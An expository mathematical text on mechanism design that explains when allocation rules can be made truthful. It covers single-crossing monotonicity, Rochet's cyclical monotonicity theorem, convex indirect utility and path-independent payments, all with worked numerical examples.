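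### Monotonicity under single crossing

To find the missing condition, take any allocation rule and set its payments by the envelope formula. Type t's utility from honesty, minus her utility from reporting s, equals U(t) − U(s) − [v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s)]. The difference in U is an integral of slopes along the outcomes that f assigns, and the term in brackets is an integral of slopes for the single outcome f(s). Honesty therefore gains her

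∫ₛᵗ [v_t(f(r),r) − v_t(f(s),r)] dr.

The mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if this integral is at least zero for all s and t.

Suppose that outcomes are numbers and that v_t(x,r) increases with x. This condition, called *single crossing*, means that higher types value an increase in the outcome more than lower types do. If f never decreases, the integral cannot be negative. When s < t, every type r between them gets an outcome f(r) ≥ f(s), so the integrand is at least zero. When s > t, every such r gets f(r) ≤ f(s), so the integrand is at most zero, but the integral runs from the higher type down to the lower one, which reverses its sign.

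Monotonicity is also necessary. Let s < t and add the constraint that stops t from reporting s to the one that stops s from reporting t. The payments cancel, leaving

∫ₛᵗ [v_t(f(t),r) − v_t(f(s),r)] dr ≥ 0.

If f(t) were below f(s), single crossing would make the integrand negative throughout, and the inequality would fail. So under single crossing, a rule is implementable exactly when it never decreases. Sinander credits Mirrlees (1976) and Spence (1974) with first showing that increasing rules are implementable in this setting.

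In the tax example, v_t = x²/t³ increases with income x, and the government wants more skilled workers to earn more, so the 50% tax passes the test. Single crossing does not require everyone to prefer larger outcomes. In *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026), a buyer's value is her type minus the loss from receiving a product that does not suit her, and the same two-part proof shows that monotonicity and the envelope condition together are necessary and sufficient. If the loss were k(x − t)² with k > 0, type t would like x = t best. But v_t = 1 + 2k(x − t) would still increase with x, so a truthful mechanism could not give a higher type a lower x.

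### Integral monotonicity without an order

When outcomes have no suitable order, the condition on the integral still applies directly. Writing it for both directions of misreporting gives *integral monotonicity*, which requires for all types s and t that

v(f(t),t) − v(f(t),s) ≥ ∫ₛᵗ v_t(f(r),r) dr ≥ v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s).

The right-hand inequality ensures that type t does not gain by reporting s, and the left-hand one ensures that type s does not gain by reporting t. When v = tq, these are the bounds on U(t) − U(s) in Myerson's proof. The rule q(t) = 1 − t violates them for types 0 and 1, where they would require 0 ≥ 1/2 ≥ 1.

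For an example without single crossing, suppose a telephone company offers two plans to customers with types between 0 and 1. Plan A is worth t to type t, and plan B is worth t². A is therefore worth t − t² more than B, a difference that is zero for types 0 and 1 and largest, at 1/4, for type 1/2. The company wants to give A to types between 1/4 and 3/4 and B to everyone else. This rule is not monotone, whichever plan we call the higher one.

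The envelope formula still gives truthful payments. We set U(0) = 0. Below type 1/4 the slope of U is 2t, so U(t) = t² and B is free. From 1/4 to 3/4 the slope is 1, so U(t) = t − 3/16 and A costs 3/16. Above 3/4 the slope is 2t again, so U(t) = t² and B is free. Exactly the types between 1/4 and 3/4 value A over B by more than 3/16, so every customer picks the plan meant for her.

If the company instead gives A only to types between 1/4 and 1/2, under the formula the lowest types get B for free and types above 1/2 get B plus a payment of 1/16. The lowest types would then report a type above 1/2 to collect the 1/16. Comparing types 0 and 1 shows that the rule violates integral monotonicity. Both get B, which is worth 1 more to type 1 than to type 0, so the integral would have to equal 1, but it is 17/16.

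Carbajal and Ely prove that integral monotonicity and the integral form of U together characterise implementable rules well beyond this case. Their theorem covers kinked valuations, where v_t may take a range of values, and types with several dimensions, where the integrals must also agree along different paths. Integral monotonicity is harder to check than the condition under single crossing, because it requires a calculation for every pair of types, not just a check that f never decreases. André Berger, Rudolf Müller and Hossein Naeemi independently found the same condition for convex or differentiable valuations and called it path monotonicity.

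### Sinander's converse

The example with q(t) = 1 − t satisfied a first-order condition as well as the envelope formula. For smooth rules the two are equivalent, because the textbook derivation can be reversed. If U changes only at the rate v_t, a small change in the report must have no first-order effect on the payoff. For a rule that jumps, or one with unordered outcomes, the derivative with respect to the report may not exist. Milgrom and Segal's proof does not use that derivative, so it does not connect the envelope formula to local optimality.

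Sinander restores the link by adding up the payoffs of many types before taking the derivative. Let every type s between r and t report s + m instead of s. The *outer first-order condition* requires the total payoff to have a slope of zero in m at m = 0:

d/dm ∫ᵣᵗ [v(f(s + m),s) − p(s + m)] ds = 0 at m = 0, for all r and t inside the type interval.

With a posted price, a type's payoff can jump as its report changes, but the total payoff across types changes smoothly. Suppose types from 1/2 upwards buy a good at a price of 1/2, and all types between 1/4 and 3/4 overstate their type by a small amount m. The outcome changes only for types within m below 1/2, who now buy the good at an average loss of about m/2 each. The total loss is therefore m²/2, which has a slope of zero at m = 0. If the price were 0.4 under the same allocation rule, these types would gain about 0.1 each. The total gain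 would be close to 0.1m, so its slope at m = 0 would be 0.1 and the condition would fail.

Under assumptions on the valuation slightly weaker than Milgrom and Segal's, Sinander proves that the envelope formula holds if and only if the outer first-order condition holds and U is absolutely continuous. The proof splits the difference between U(s + m) and U(s) into two steps. Type s first receives the outcome and payment of type s + m, and then her type rises to s + m while her outcome and payment stay fixed. We divide both steps by m, integrate over the types from r to t, and let m shrink to zero. The whole difference tends to U(t) − U(r), and the second step tends to the integral of v_t along f. The first step is the total gain from imitation, so its slope is

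U(t) − U(r) − ∫ᵣᵗ v_t(f(s),s) ds.

This is zero for all r and t exactly when the envelope formula holds. U must also be absolutely continuous, because an integral over types does not change when the outcome of a single type changes. A mechanism that gives one type the wrong utility can therefore satisfy the outer condition but violate the envelope formula at that type.

The converse provides a general method for proving that increasing rules are implementable. The designer first chooses payments that satisfy the envelope formula. By the converse, small misreports then bring no first-order gain in total, and a version of single crossing extends this local property to large misreports. Sinander's proof carries out these steps for increasing rules that are suitably continuous and approximates other increasing rules by such rules. The envelope formula alone is not sufficient for truthfulness.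 With q(t) = 1 − t and payments that satisfy the formula, every type gains m²/2 by overstating by m, even though the slope of the total gain at m = 0 is zero.

With quasi-linear utility, the integral argument above gives this result for partially ordered outcomes, since it only compares f(r) with f(s). Sinander proves the result for a wide class of ordered outcomes without assuming that utility is linear in money. Earlier results without that assumption required outcomes to be numbers in an interval.

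Sinander applies the theorem to a seller of information. An outcome is the distribution of beliefs that a buyer may hold after seeing a signal, and one signal ranks above another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. In one example, buyers forecast an event, and a buyer's type t is how much she cares about her reputation as a forecaster. If two results are equally likely, her expected payoff is about 0.71t without information and t with full information, so learning the result in advance is worth about 0.29t to her. Under Sinander's single-crossing condition, every rule that gives higher types more informative signals is implementable.

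The reverse does not hold, because some implementable rules give two types signals that cannot be ranked by informativeness. Buyers of these two types would both gain by sharing what they learn. Sinander shows that if the seller must also rule out gains from sharing, only the increasing rules remain.

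## Rochet's cyclical monotonicity theorem

Unlike the envelope formula, Rochet's theorem does not need types that vary smoothly. The type space can be an interval, a short list, a set of vectors or a set with no structure, and the outcomes can be anything. The theorem holds whenever utility is linear in money and every type puts a finite value on every outcome.

### The type graph

As before, the incentive constraints limit how much more one type can pay than another:

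p(t) − p(s) ≤ ℓ(s,t), where ℓ(s,t) = v(f(t),t) − v(f(s),t).

The limit ℓ(s,t) is how much more type t values her own outcome than type s's outcome. When she values type s's outcome more, the limit is negative and she must pay less than type s.

Heydenreich and colleagues collect these limits in a *type graph*. It has one node for each type and an arc from each type s to each type t, with *arc length* ℓ(s,t). The length of a path is the sum of its arc lengths, and a cycle is a path that ends where it began. Rochet's theorem states that an allocation rule is implementable if and only if no finite cycle has negative length:

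ℓ(t₁,t₂) + ℓ(t₂,t₃) + … + ℓ(tₖ,t₁) ≥ 0 for every finite list of types t₁, …, tₖ.

This condition is *cyclical monotonicity*. *Weak monotonicity* is the same condition applied only to cycles of two types. The earlier rule that gives the good to type 20 and nothing to type 30 fails even weak monotonicity, because ℓ(20,30) = −30 and ℓ(30,20) = 20, which gives the cycle a length of −10.

With several agents, each of the single-agent problems described earlier has its own type graph, and the condition must hold in all of them.

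### The proof

Suppose first that some payment rule p makes f truthful. When we add the constraints for all the arcs of a cycle, the payments cancel, because each type's payment appears on the left-hand side once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The length of the cycle is therefore at least zero.

The converse is harder, because we have to produce payments from a condition that does not involve them. Fix any type a, and let p(t) be the infimum of the lengths of all finite paths from a to t. The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, which exists even if the set has no smallest member. We include the path from a to itself with no arcs, which has length zero.

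These payments are finite. The single arc from a to t is a path, so p(t) is at most ℓ(a,t). Adding the arc from t back to a turns any path from a to t into a cycle. The cycle's length is at least zero, so the path's length is at least −ℓ(t,a). This bound holds for every path, so p(t) is also at least −ℓ(t,a).

The payments also satisfy every constraint. For any types s and t and any small ε > 0, some path from a to s has a length of at most p(s) + ε. Adding the arc from s to t gives a path from a to t, and p(t) is at most the length of that path:

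p(t) ≤ p(s) + ε + ℓ(s,t).

Since ε can be as small as we like, p(t) − p(s) ≤ ℓ(s,t). This completes the proof.

In Hart and Nisan's example, where types 0, 20 and 30 win with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, the arc lengths are as follows.

| From | To type 0 | To type 20 | To type 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | – | 10 | 30 |
| Type 20 | 0 | – | 15 |
| Type 30 | 0 | −10 | – |

The graph has three cycles of two types, with lengths 10, 30 and 5, and two cycles of three types, with lengths 25 and 20. None of these lengths is negative, so the rule is implementable. The shortest path from type 0 to type 20 is the direct arc, of length 10. The shortest path from type 0 to type 30 goes through type 20 and has length 10 + 15 = 25. The construction's payments are therefore 0, 10 and 25, the same as those from Myerson's formula.

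Heydenreich and colleagues note that there may be no shortest path when there are infinitely many types. For example, if types fill the interval from 0 to 30 and type s wins with probability s/30, the direct arc from 0 to 30 has length 30. A path through 10 and 20 has length 20, and one through every whole number has length 15.5. Adding stops always shortens the path, and the infimum is Myerson's payment of 15, which no finite path attains.

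### Utilities and the change of sign

Rochet writes the theorem with the opposite inequality, because he starts from the earlier form of the constraint in utilities,

U(t) − U(s) ≥ v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s).

Rochet calls the right-hand side the *incremental utility*. Adding these constraints around a cycle makes the utilities cancel, so the incremental utilities must sum to at most zero.

A single arc length is not the negative of the corresponding incremental utility. The two are related by

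ℓ(s,t) = [v(f(t),t) − v(f(s),s)] − [v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s)].

The first bracket is the change in what types get from their own outcomes. These changes cancel around any cycle, so the arc lengths sum to minus the sum of the incremental utilities. In Hart and Nisan's example, the cycle from 0 to 20 to 30 and back to 0 has arc lengths 10, 15 and 0, which sum to 25. Its incremental utilities are 0, 5 and −30, which sum to −25.

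By the same relation, a shorter path in payments has a larger sum of incremental utilities, so U(t) − U(a) is the supremum of those sums over all paths from a to t.

Both versions of the condition amount to a comparison without any payments in it:

v(f(t₁),t₁) + … + v(f(tₖ),tₖ) ≥ v(f(t₁),t₂) + … + v(f(tₖ),t₁).

On the left, each type has her own outcome, and on the right, each has passed it to the next type in the cycle. An allocation rule is implementable exactly when no group of types can increase their total value by passing outcomes around in this way.

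### Three types that pass every test in pairs

Suppose a seller has two goods, and a buyer's type lists her values for them. The type space contains (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The next table shows each type's probability of getting each good, and how much each type values each outcome.

| Reported type | Probabilities | Worth to (0,0) | Worth to (1,0) | Worth to (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (3/4, 0) | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
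| (1,0) | (1, 3/4) | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| (0,1) | (0, 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The rule satisfies weak monotonicity because no two types can raise their total value by swapping outcomes. The total falls from 1 to 3/4 if (0,0) and (1,0) swap, from 1/4 to 0 if (0,0) and (0,1) swap, and from 5/4 to 3/4 if (1,0) and (0,1) swap. The seller could therefore find truthful payments for any two of these types alone.

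For all three together, no payments work. Three of the six incentive constraints are

p(1,0) − p(0,0) ≤ 1/4,

p(0,1) − p(1,0) ≤ −1/2,

p(0,0) − p(0,1) ≤ 0,

and they add up to 0 ≤ −1/4.

Suppose type (0,0) pays nothing. Type (1,0) can then pay at most 1/4, since otherwise she would report (0,0) and take a free 3/4 chance of the first good. Type (0,1) prefers the outcome of type (1,0) to her own by 1/2, so she must pay at least 1/2 less, which means the seller must give her at least 1/4. But type (0,0) cares only about money, so she will report (0,1) to collect it. Paying (0,0) the same amount lowers the most that (1,0) can pay by that amount, so (0,1) must again receive at least 1/4 more than (0,0). In the type graph, each further trip around the cycle shortens the path by 1/4, so the infimum in Rochet's construction is minus infinity.

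The conflict disappears if type (1,0) gets the second good with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4, because the cycle then has length zero. With payments of 0 for (0,0), 1/4 for (1,0) and 0 for (0,1), truthful reporting is optimal for all three types.

### Ordered types

With a single good, Myerson needed to compare types only in pairs. The cycle condition reduces to his monotonicity condition whenever types and outcomes are ordered and single crossing holds. The constraints for pairs of types imply that f never decreases, so it remains to show that if f never decreases, longer cycles add no further constraints.

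Take any cycle, let t be its highest type, and let s and u be the types just before and just after it. If we skip t and go straight from s to u, the cycle becomes shorter by

ℓ(s,t) + ℓ(t,u) − ℓ(s,u) = [v(f(t),t) − v(f(s),t)] − [v(f(t),u) − v(f(s),u)].

The first bracket is what type t gains when f(t) replaces f(s), and the second is what type u gains from the same change. Since f(t) is at least as high as f(s), and t is at least as high as u, single crossing makes the difference nonnegative. Removing the highest type from a cycle therefore never increases its length. We can repeat this step until one type is left, and a cycle of one type has length zero. The original cycle is at least as long, so its length is nonnegative.

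In Hart and Nisan's example, the cycle from 0 to 30 to 20 and back to 0 has length 20. Removing type 30 reduces the length to 10, and removing type 20 as well reduces it to zero. The argument uses no derivatives or intermediate types, so it still holds when the type space has gaps. It does require the types to be ordered, though. In the two-good example, removing type (1,0) increases the cycle's length from −1/4 to 1/4.

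*Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) applies this property to a menu with one contract and one premium for each type of customer. It checks Rochet's inequality for two ordered types, then extends it to every finite cycle. Because the resulting menu is incentive compatible, Milgrom and Segal's theorem gives the customers' utility as an integral.

### Rockafellar's convex functions

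The cycle condition comes from convex analysis. A *subgradient* of a convex function at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and lies nowhere above it. George Minty had shown that the subgradients of a convex function are monotone, which is the condition for pairs. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, asked when the reverse construction is possible. Given a collection of points xᵢ, each with a slope yᵢ, is there a convex function that has every yᵢ as a subgradient at xᵢ? The answer is yes exactly when

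y₁·(x₂ − x₁) + y₂·(x₃ − x₂) + … + yₖ·(x₁ − xₖ) ≤ 0

for every finite cycle of points in the collection.

If the points are types, the slopes are outcomes and type t values outcome q at t·q, this is Rochet's condition in utilities, and the convex function is the indirect utility U. Rockafellar built this function the same way as above, as a supremum of sums along paths from a fixed point.

*Monotone mappings* (Border, 2019) explains why a supremum is the natural choice. We can recover a function of one variable from its slopes by starting at a point where its value is known and adding up slope times distance over many small steps. If the function is convex, the slope at the start of a step times the distance never exceeds the function's change over that step. The sums therefore never exceed the total change, and their supremum equals it. In several dimensions the steps need not follow a straight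 line, but the same bound holds.

Rochet saw that the argument works for any valuation v(a,t), not just the product t·q, and that types need not be vectors. Rockafellar was visiting Paris while Rochet was working on the paper, and encouraged him to generalise the result. De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany (2023), in *60 years of cyclic monotonicity*, credit the version for arbitrary sets to both Rochet and Ludger Rüschendorf.

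In 1966 Rockafellar knew that checking pairs of points is enough to establish cyclical monotonicity in one dimension but not in several. He thought it plausible that cycles of d + 1 points would be enough in d dimensions, though he had not seriously investigated it. Edgar Asplund's work on rotations shows that this is false even in the plane. *Fitzpatrick functions, cyclic monotonicity and Rockafellar’s antiderivative* (Bartz, Bauschke and colleagues, 2005) gives a simpler proof of Asplund's result that a rotation by 180/n degrees satisfies the condition for all cycles of n points but violates it for some cycle of n + 1.

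We can turn such a rotation into an allocation rule for two goods. Let the types fill a disc of radius 1 around (1,1), and write x for the difference between a type and (1,1). The rule rotates x anticlockwise by 60 degrees, halves it and adds it to the probabilities (1/2,1/2). By Asplund's result, every cycle of two or three types passes. Now take four types spaced evenly around the edge of the disc, and give each type's outcome to the next type anticlockwise. The rotated direction lies 60 degrees from a type's own direction but only 30 degrees from that of the next type. Total value therefore rises by 4 × 1/2 × (cos 30° − cos 60°), or about 0.73, so no payments can make the rule truthful. With smaller angles, the shortest cycle that fails can be as long as we like.

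### Purchases and money pumps

In the abstract of his original paper, *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), Rochet points to an analogy with revealed preference theory, which concerns whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function. Suppose we observe several lists of prices and the bundle of goods bought at each. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem states that a continuous and increasing utility function can explain the purchases if and only if no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the work that grew out of this theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Teo and Vohra (2003), in *Afriat’s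 Theorem and Negative Cycles*, give a short proof that turns the question into a search for a negative cycle in a graph.

The match with Rochet's theorem is exact when the consumer's utility is linear in money, so that she chooses the bundle x that maximises u(x) minus its cost. We know the costs and look for u, just as in mechanism design we know the valuations and look for payments. The inequalities are the same if we treat each price list as a type, the bundle bought as its outcome, the negative of the cost as the value, and −u(x) as the payment.

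In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) describe a violation of the cycle condition as a *money pump*. In their example, a consumer buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second at prices of 1 and 2. Later she buys 2 units of the first and 1 of the second at prices of 2 and 1. Each time she pays 5, although the other bundle would have cost 4. A trader who knows her plans can sell her each bundle when she wants it and buy the other one at the same prices. The trader makes 1 each time and ends with no goods. Some well-behaved utility function linear in money can explain a set of purchases if and only if they allow no such profit.

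Afriat's condition is weaker. For example, a consumer who buys 1 unit of a good at a price of 1 and 2 units at a price of 2 passes his test, since she may have had more to spend the second time. But a trader could make a profit of 1 from her, so her purchases fail the cycle condition. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, traces the difference to the value of an extra unit of money. If that value may change between purchases, the two models explain the same data. Sákovics argues that this value is roughly constant in the short run, and that empirical studies should therefore use the stricter test.

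Lanier and colleagues also prove that the most a trader can extract from the consumer equals the smallest total utility the consumer could have wasted under any well-behaved utility function linear in money. The two-good example has a similar property. Passing outcomes around the cycle raises total value by 1/4, so under any payments the types' gains from their best lies sum to at least 1/4. With payments of 0 for (0,0), 1/4 for (1,0) and −1/4 for (0,1), only (0,0) gains from lying, and it gains exactly 1/4.

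### Matching outcomes to types

The cycle condition is also central to *optimal transport*, the study of how to match two collections at the lowest total cost or the highest total value. A standard example matches bakeries to the cafés they supply. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, explain that the pairs in an optimal match must satisfy the cycle condition, because otherwise we could improve the match by reassigning the same bakeries and cafés around some cycle. Conversely, under standard continuity and integrability conditions, any match whose pairs satisfy the cycle condition is optimal.

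In mechanism design, the two collections are types and outcomes. Optimal transport attaches a number to each member of both collections, so that the two numbers add up to at least the value of any possible pair and exactly to the value of each pair in the match. For types and outcomes, these numbers are the indirect utilities and the menu prices:

U(t) + π(a) ≥ v(a,t), with equality when a = f(t).

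This is the earlier description of U(t) as the most that type t can get from the menu.

Implementable rules are thus efficient in a limited sense. Given how much of each outcome there is, they allocate outcomes to the types who value them most, but they may still waste value by handing out poor outcomes. A rule that gives nobody anything is implementable, as is Myerson's auction, which sometimes leaves the good unsold. Fahli and Galichon observe that the inequalities do not involve the distributions of the two collections. Whether a rule is implementable for a single agent therefore does not depend on how likely the seller thinks each type is.

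### What the theorem leaves to be done

The proof used finite values to bound path lengths below by −ℓ(t,a). This bound is useless if ℓ(t,a) is infinite, meaning that a path cannot return directly from t to a. This can happen when some misreports are impossible, for instance because a claim requires documents that the agent does not have. We can assign such a report a value of minus infinity, which makes the arc length infinite.

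Cyclical monotonicity may then be too weak. Suppose there are types a and b and a further type for each whole number n. Type n can report a, whose outcome is worth as much to her as her own, so she must pay no more than a. Type b can report any type n, whose outcome is worth n more to her than her own, so she must pay at least n less than type n. No other misreports are possible. The graph then has no finite cycle of two or more types, so the condition holds trivially. But b would have to pay at least n less than a for every n, which no finite payments allow. De Pascale and colleagues show that *path-boundedness* works in general. It requires that, for each pair of types, the total lengths of all paths from one to the other have a common finite lower bound. When all values are finite, it is equivalent to cyclical monotonicity.

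The number of cycles is a more common difficulty. It is enough to check those that visit no type twice, because any other cycle splits into such cycles. There are 5 of these for three types and 1,112,073 for ten. Shortest-path algorithms can test a finite graph without listing its cycles. An infinite type space has infinitely many cycles, and the rotations show that checking only cycles up to some fixed length is not enough in general.

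The problem becomes finite again if the rule uses only a few outcomes. Heydenreich and colleagues define an *allocation graph*, whose nodes are the outcomes that the rule assigns. The arc from outcome a to outcome b has length

inf [v(b,t) − v(a,t)] over all types t with f(t) = b.

A rule is implementable exactly when this smaller graph has no negative cycle. In the earlier telephone example, plan A is worth t − t² more than plan B to type t. If types from 1/4 to 3/4 get A and all others get B, the arc from B to A has length 3/16 and the arc from A to B has length −3/16. These two arcs form the only cycle we need to check, whereas the original graph had infinitely many. Their lengths sum to zero, so the rule is implementable. If only types from 1/4 to 1/2 get A, the arc from A to B has length −1/4, so the cycle has length −1/16 and the rule is not implementable.

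Even when a rule is cyclically monotone, the theorem may not give its payments in a convenient form, because it defines them as an infimum over all paths. Under single crossing, a shortest path from the lowest type goes through the types in order, so Myerson's formula needs only one integral. With several goods, the shortest path can depend on the allocation rule. In the repaired two-good example, type (1,0) gets the second good with probability 1/2, and the shortest path from (0,0) to (0,1) goes through (1,0). If (1,0) never got the second good, the shortest path would be the direct arc.

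## Convex utility and path-independent payments in several dimensions

Rochet's cycle condition takes a simpler form when types are vectors and values are linear in them. Suppose a seller has m goods. A type t lists the buyer's value for each good, and an outcome x lists her probability of getting each one, so type t values x at t·x = t₁x₁ + … + tₘxₘ. If the type space T is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its types, then an allocation rule is implementable exactly when its outcomes are slopes of a convex function on T. That function is the indirect utility U.

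The linearity assumption can accommodate any setting with finitely many outcomes, of any kind. We let the type list the buyer's value for every outcome, and her expected value for a lottery is then linear in that list. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) extends this to any set of outcomes by treating a type as a function that assigns a value to each outcome.

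### Outcomes as slopes

The theorem states that f is implementable if and only if there is a convex function U on T that has f(t) as a subgradient at every type t:

U(s) ≥ U(t) + f(t)·(s − t) for all s and t in T.

The payments are then p(t) = t·f(t) − U(t).

For the proof, first suppose that some payments make f truthful, and let U be the resulting indirect utility. Type s values the outcome f(t) at f(t)·(s − t) more than type t does, so she gets U(t) + f(t)·(s − t) by reporting t. Incentive compatibility requires this to be at most U(s), which is the subgradient inequality. For each fixed report, the payoff is a linear function of the true type plus a constant. U is the maximum of these functions over all reports, so it is convex.

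Conversely, suppose f selects subgradients of a convex U, and set p(t) = t·f(t) − U(t). An agent of type s gets U(s) if she reports truthfully. If she reports t, she gets s·f(t) − p(t) = U(t) + f(t)·(s − t), which is at most U(s) because f(t) is a subgradient of U at t, so truthful reporting is optimal.

Kolesnikov (2024), in *Auctions and mass transportation*, describes a case in which the convex function is easy to draw. One buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller has no costs, and earns most by charging 2/3 for either good alone and (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862, for both. Indirect utility is

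U(t) = max(0, t₁ − 2/3, t₂ − 2/3, t₁ + t₂ − 0.862).

The graph of the buyer's utility function has four flat pieces, whose slopes, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), are the four outcomes on the menu. The pieces meet at types indifferent between two options. This menu earns average revenue of 0.549, compared with 0.5 from selling each good separately at its best price and 0.544 from selling only the pair.

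The theorem also covers payments for forecasts. A forecaster's type is her probability distribution over events, and her expected reward from a given report is linear in that distribution. Suppose she believes rain has probability t. If she reports s, she receives 1 − (1 − s)² if it rains and 1 − s² if it does not. Her expected reward is 1 − t + 2ts − s², which is largest at s = t. An honest report therefore gives her an expected reward of U(t) = 1 − t + t², a convex function. Frongillo and Kash treat such scoring rules and truthful mechanisms as special cases of one characterisation.

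### The same utility by every route

The envelope formula now follows from applying Myerson's argument along a line. Weak monotonicity takes the form

(f(t) − f(s))·(t − s) ≥ 0.

As the type moves in a straight line from s to t, the quantity f(r)·(t − s) at the current type r therefore never falls. It plays the same role as the winning probability in Myerson's lemma, and the same bounds give

U(t) − U(s) = ∫₀¹ f(s + λ(t − s))·(t − s) dλ.

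This is the *line integral* of f along the segment, written ∫ f(r)·dr. For a route made of several segments, we add their integrals. The difference U(t) − U(s) does not depend on the route, so the line integral must be the same along every route from s to t. Equivalently, it must be zero around every closed route. Mathematicians call a rule with this property *conservative*.

Weak monotonicity and path independence are also sufficient. Bedard and Goeree (2025), in *Tropical analysis*, connect them to the cycle condition by drawing straight lines between the types in a cycle. On the line from one type t to the next type s, the integrand starts at f(t)·(s − t) and never falls, so

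f(t)·(s − t) ≤ ∫ f(r)·dr along the segment from t to s.

The left-hand side is the incremental utility in Rochet's theorem. If we add these inequalities around the cycle, the incremental utilities sum to at most the integral around a closed path, which is zero. The cycle condition therefore holds, so f is implementable.

Myerson's formula gives the change in utility along any line, and Rochet's cycle condition ensures that the changes along different lines are consistent. With a single good, they are always consistent, because a closed route can only go up and down the same interval, so the integrals cancel.

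The segment argument does not cover curved routes, which can run entirely through types where U has a kink. Krishna and Maenner (2001), in *Convex Potentials with an Application to Mechanism Design*, proved that the line integral still gives the change in U when U is a convex function on a convex set, even if U is not differentiable everywhere. Bedard and Goeree illustrate the difficulty with U(t) = max(t₁² + t₂², 1), which is flat inside the unit circle, rises outside it, and has no gradient on the circle itself. Its subgradients at a type t on the circle are the vectors αt with α between 0 and 2, and f could assign any of them. All of them are perpendicular to the direction of travel around the circle, so the integral is zero, which matches the constant value of U there.

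### Symmetry and positive semidefiniteness

If f is continuously differentiable, we can test path independence without computing any integrals. When f is the gradient of U, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to tⱼ is the second derivative of U with respect to tᵢ and tⱼ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so

∂fᵢ/∂tⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂tᵢ for all goods i and j.

The matrix of derivatives of f must be symmetric. So if the buyer's value for the second good rises slightly, her chance of getting the first good must change by the same amount as her chance of getting the second would if her value for the first rose equally.

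Symmetry is also sufficient for path independence on a convex type space. With two goods, by Green's theorem, the line integral anticlockwise around a closed route equals the integral of ∂f₂/∂t₁ − ∂f₁/∂t₂ over the area inside. This area lies within T because T is convex, so if the two derivatives are equal everywhere, the integral is zero. With more goods, the same argument applies to every flat triangle of types, and we can divide any closed polygon into such triangles.

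Weak monotonicity adds a second requirement, that the derivative matrix D be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that h·Dh is at least zero for every direction h. A smooth rule on a convex type space is implementable exactly when D is symmetric and positive semidefinite at every type. Rochet compares these conditions to Slutsky's equations in consumer theory, which require a similar symmetry in how demand for each good responds to the prices of the others.

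Neither requirement implies the other. The rule f(t) = (t₂, t₁) on the unit square has a symmetric derivative matrix, and its line integrals give U(t) = t₁t₂ along every path, but U is not convex. The payments are also t₁t₂, so types (1,0) and (0,1) pay nothing, but each gets the good that is worthless to her. Each would gain 1 by reporting the other's type.

### A monotone rule whose payments disagree

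The opposite failure is harder to see. Take the unit square of types and the rule

f(t) = ((3 + t₁ − 3t₂)/4, (3t₁ + t₂)/4).

Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. If two types differ by d = (d₁, d₂), their outcomes differ by ((d₁ − 3d₂)/4, (3d₁ + d₂)/4). The cross terms cancel in the inner product of these differences, leaving (d₁² + d₂²)/4. This is positive whenever the types differ, so the rule satisfies weak monotonicity strictly. But ∂f₁/∂t₂ is −3/4 and ∂f₂/∂t₁ is 3/4, so the derivative matrix is not symmetric.

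We can try to compute the payment of type (1,1) anyway, starting from U(0,0) = 0. One route follows the bottom edge of the square to (1,0), then goes up the right edge. Only t₁ changes on the bottom edge, where f₁ = (3 + t₁)/4 integrates to 7/8. Only t₂ changes on the right edge, where f₂ = (3 + t₂)/4 also integrates to 7/8. Type (1,1) should therefore get a utility of 7/4.

The other route goes up the left edge to (0,1) and then along the top. The integrand is t₂/4 on the left edge and t₁/4 along the top. Each integrates to 1/8, so the total utility is 1/4. Type (1,1) receives the outcome (1/4, 1), which is worth 5/4 to her. Subtracting her utility for each route from 5/4 gives the payments below, which include the one for the straight diagonal.

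| Route from (0,0) to (1,1) | Utility of type (1,1) | Payment of type (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Through (1,0) | 7/4 | −1/2 |
| Along the diagonal | 1 | 1/4 |
| Through (0,1) | 1/4 | 1 |

With the first payment, type (0,0) would report (1,1) to collect 1/2. With the last, type (1,1) would report (0,0) to get a 3/4 chance of the first good for free, which gives her a utility of 3/4 instead of 1/4. The diagonal payment prevents both lies, and the same formula makes truthful reporting optimal among all the types on the diagonal. The formula fails once we add the types on the edges, because truthfulness requires U to rise from (0,0) to (1,1) by 7/4 along the bottom and right edges but by 1/4 along the left and top edges.

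The gap of 3/2 between the two outer routes follows from Green's theorem, since ∂f₂/∂t₁ − ∂f₁/∂t₂ is 3/2 everywhere and the square has area 1. The gap also measures how badly the rule violates the cycle condition. If each of the four corner types passes her outcome to the next corner anticlockwise, total value rises from 5/2 to 7/2. With types spaced 1/10 apart around the edge, the increase is 1.45, and it approaches 3/2 as the spacing shrinks. Three of the four corners, with their outcomes, form the earlier example of three types that pass every pairwise test.

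Payments can make the rule truthful if we remove the terms that break the symmetry. The new rule f(t) = ((3 + t₁)/4, t₂/4) has U(t) = (6t₁ + t₁² + t₂²)/8, which is convex, and payments of (t₁² + t₂²)/8. We can write these payments as a price of 2(x₁ − 3/4)² + 2x₂² for each outcome x on the menu. Type t then buys probability of each good until its marginal price equals her value for the good.

### Rules that jump

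Many mechanisms assign one outcome to a whole region of types and a different outcome to the next region, so the allocation rule f has no derivative at the border. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999) give a geometric test for such rules in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*. They divide the type space into finitely many regions with piecewise smooth boundaries and assume that f is continuous inside each. The rule is then path independent if and only if it is path independent within each region and every jump in f is perpendicular to the boundary where it occurs.

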